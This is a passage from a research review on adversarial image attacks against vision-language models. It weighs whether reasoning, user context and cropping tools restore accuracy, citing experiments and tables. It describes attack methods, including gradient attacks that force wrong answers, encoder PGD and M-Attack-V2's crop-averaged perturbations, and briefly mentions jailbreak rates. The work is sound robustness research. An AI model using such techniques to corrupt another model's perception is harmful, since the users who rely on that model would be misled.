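Before o1 was released, Wang, Han and colleagues concluded in *Stop Reasoning!* that reasoning made multimodal models slightly harder to attack, but that most of this benefit disappeared when the attack made the model skip its reasoning.

The choice of questions makes the benefit look larger than it was for some models. The test included only questions that a model had answered correctly with reasoning, so OpenFlamingo started at 100% on everyday scenes with reasoning but only 34.8% without it. An attack on the answer letter cut these figures to 11.1% and 3.5%, about a tenth of the starting accuracy in both cases. LLaVA did benefit, keeping 36.2% with reasoning but less than 1% without it.

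Part of LLaVA's advantage may come from a weaker attack. To save time, Wang, Han and colleagues computed the gradient with a stored copy of the model's output, which they refreshed every ten steps. When the model reasoned, the attack therefore often targeted an answer that followed outdated reasoning.

Later work has mostly supported their cautious conclusion. In tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, the attack had largely determined the answer before the reasoning began. O-Attack still succeeds without trying to stop or redirect the reasoning.

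### What reasoning can recover

A model that looks at a picture once can reason only about the vectors it received. Let C be the true content of the picture, Z the vectors of the attacked version, q the question and A the answer. The model produces its reasoning and its answer from Z and q alone, so

$$I(C; A \mid q) \le I(C; Z \mid q)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Reasoning can make better use of the evidence in Z, but it cannot add evidence that the attack has removed.

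Suppose a photograph shows a snowy street and the question is "What season is it?" One attack pushes the model towards "summer" but leaves most of the scene's vectors intact. Another replaces them with those of a beach. In both cases, the model initially favours summer by 20 to 1. It then lists three clues and weighs them as independent evidence (the numbers are invented):

| | Scene mostly intact | Scene replaced by a beach |
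|---|---|---|
| Odds of summer to winter before reasoning | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| First clue | Snow, 10 to 1 for winter | Sand, 10 to 1 for summer |
| Second clue | Thick coats, 5 to 1 for winter | Swimsuits, 5 to 1 for summer |
| Third clue | Bare trees, 3 to 1 for winter | Parasols, 3 to 1 for summer |
| Odds of summer to winter after reasoning | 1 to 7.5 | 3,000 to 1 |

The same reasoning corrects the first answer but makes the model far more certain of the second, because all the clues in the second case come from the same false scene and look consistent. A model can also explain away a clue that does not fit. In *Stop Reasoning!*, a model that mistook a panda for a bison explained the black-and-white fur by calling the picture a black-and-white photograph.

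McDonald and colleagues observed both cases with an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Three versions of LLaVA described the photograph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a class from each description alone. Ordinary LLaVA described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. LLaVA with a FARE encoder described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" both times. LLaVA with ΔCLIP, the most robust of the three, described a black bird that was possibly a duck, and Claude chose "redshank", a wading bird, at low effort and the correct "American coot" at high effort.

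They also compared direct answers with short written reasoning on all 200 photographs:

| Accuracy on Attack-Bard | Unaltered, direct | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary CLIP | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, ΔCLIP | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
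| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The LLaVA models chose among 30 labels and the two larger models among 1,000. For all three models without a robust encoder, reasoning widened the accuracy gap between unaltered and attacked pictures, because it helped more on the unaltered ones. With the robust encoders FARE and ΔCLIP, it helped about equally on both. McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. The ΔCLIP result supports this only weakly. That model's encoder already kept the attack from lowering accuracy, so reasoning brought only its usual gain.

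Much longer reasoning led to a similar result. McDonald and colleagues made a version of InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason, write up to thousands of tokens per picture. The extra reasoning helped significantly only after they fine-tuned the encoder with FARE's method. On an attacked photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the robust version mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. The ordinary version mentioned it four times, wrote that it was absent and answered incorrectly. However, the more robust versions trained with a budget of 4/255 were more accurate under attack at the start but gained less from longer reasoning.

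### When the answer conflicts with the context

When an attack alters only the image, the question can contain unaltered evidence about the scene. If a user mentions that the snowy street was photographed in Oslo in January, but the model identifies a beach, the mismatch is a reason to treat the image as unreliable.

McDonald and colleagues tested a simple form of this defence. They asked the model for the shape of a football and told it to trust an accompanying sentence, which described the ball as round, if the picture disagreed. They repeated this sentence up to five times as a substitute for having the model reason. They then used a white-box attack with a very large budget of 64/255 to try to force the answer "Cube". Over twelve tests of this kind, the attack succeeded against ordinary LLaVA after an average of 6.2 steps without the sentence and 7.4 with five repetitions. For LLaVA with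 ΔCLIP, the averages were 25.4 and 63.2 steps, and the attack worked by making the ball look more like a cube.

Context therefore helped mainly when the encoder was robust. The attack was white-box and could adapt to the sentence, so context might help more against a transfer attack by someone who does not know what the user will write.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that long chains of reasoning bias models towards text and reduce attention to the image. This could weaken an attack if the text is correct context from the user, but strengthen it if the text is the model's own false description from a few sentences earlier.

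### Looking again with crops and tools

Some models can look at a picture again while they reason, by cropping and enlarging a region and receiving the result as a new image. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) credits o3 with popularising this technique. It could overcome the limit described above, because a new crop produces new vectors and the altered pixels still show the true scene to a person, but the crop also contains the attacker's changes.

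No study from 2026 appears to test such a model on questions about attacked photographs. In the closest experiment, *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 and a related model choose the region most relevant to the question, then answer from both the crop and the whole picture. They tested eight kinds of ordinary image damage and four white-box attacks on the encoder. The table shows LLaVA's results under PGD, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

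| Accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unaltered, no crop | Unaltered, with crop | Attacked, no crop | Attacked, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 58.0% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| Receipts (SROIE) | 9.0% | 33.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 17.0% | 21.0% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Pictures with text (TextCaps) | 52.0% | 61.6% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

Across both models and all types of damage and attack, accuracy was higher with the crop in 79 of 96 comparisons. But accuracy also fell further with the crop, by an average of 26.3% of its starting value compared with 18.6% without it. This is partly because a model that scores only 9% on unaltered receipts can't fall much further. Still, the attack removed most of the crop's advantage on receipts and all of it on pictures with text.

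The model's choice of region is another weak point. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped more when the damage or attack moved the chosen region away from the right one. Their attacks only disturbed the encoder's vectors, and an attacker who deliberately steered the choice towards an irrelevant region might do more harm.

Attackers can also prepare for cropping. M-Attack-V2 averages its gradient over ten crops at each step. Zhao and colleagues write the gradient for crop k as a part μ that all crops share plus a part ξ<sub>k</sub> specific to that crop, so the average over K crops is

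$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k = \mu + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k$$

The crop-specific parts partly cancel out, leaving a pattern that works on many crops. A model that zooms in on such a picture may find the same false scene again and treat it as confirmation. The 98% success rate on o3 is consistent with this concern, although the test did not isolate the effect of cropping.

It is also unclear how much models use what their tools return. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* cites several studies in which most of the gain from training models to use image tools came from the models' own abilities, not from the returned images. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that calling an image tool reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to obtain forbidden content) by about 30% in relative terms, and that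 the content of the returned image did not explain the drop. They suggest that the call itself shifts the model's internal vectors in a direction linked to safety. Such a shift would not help a model that has misread an image, for example by mistaking a snowy street for a beach.

Using a separate program to choose the regions makes the answer depend less on the model's initial processing of the image. When Xu and colleagues added crops chosen by Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches for what the question mentions, accuracy on damaged and attacked images rose by about 6% on average. The detector also receives the altered image, so an attacker could try to fool both models at once.
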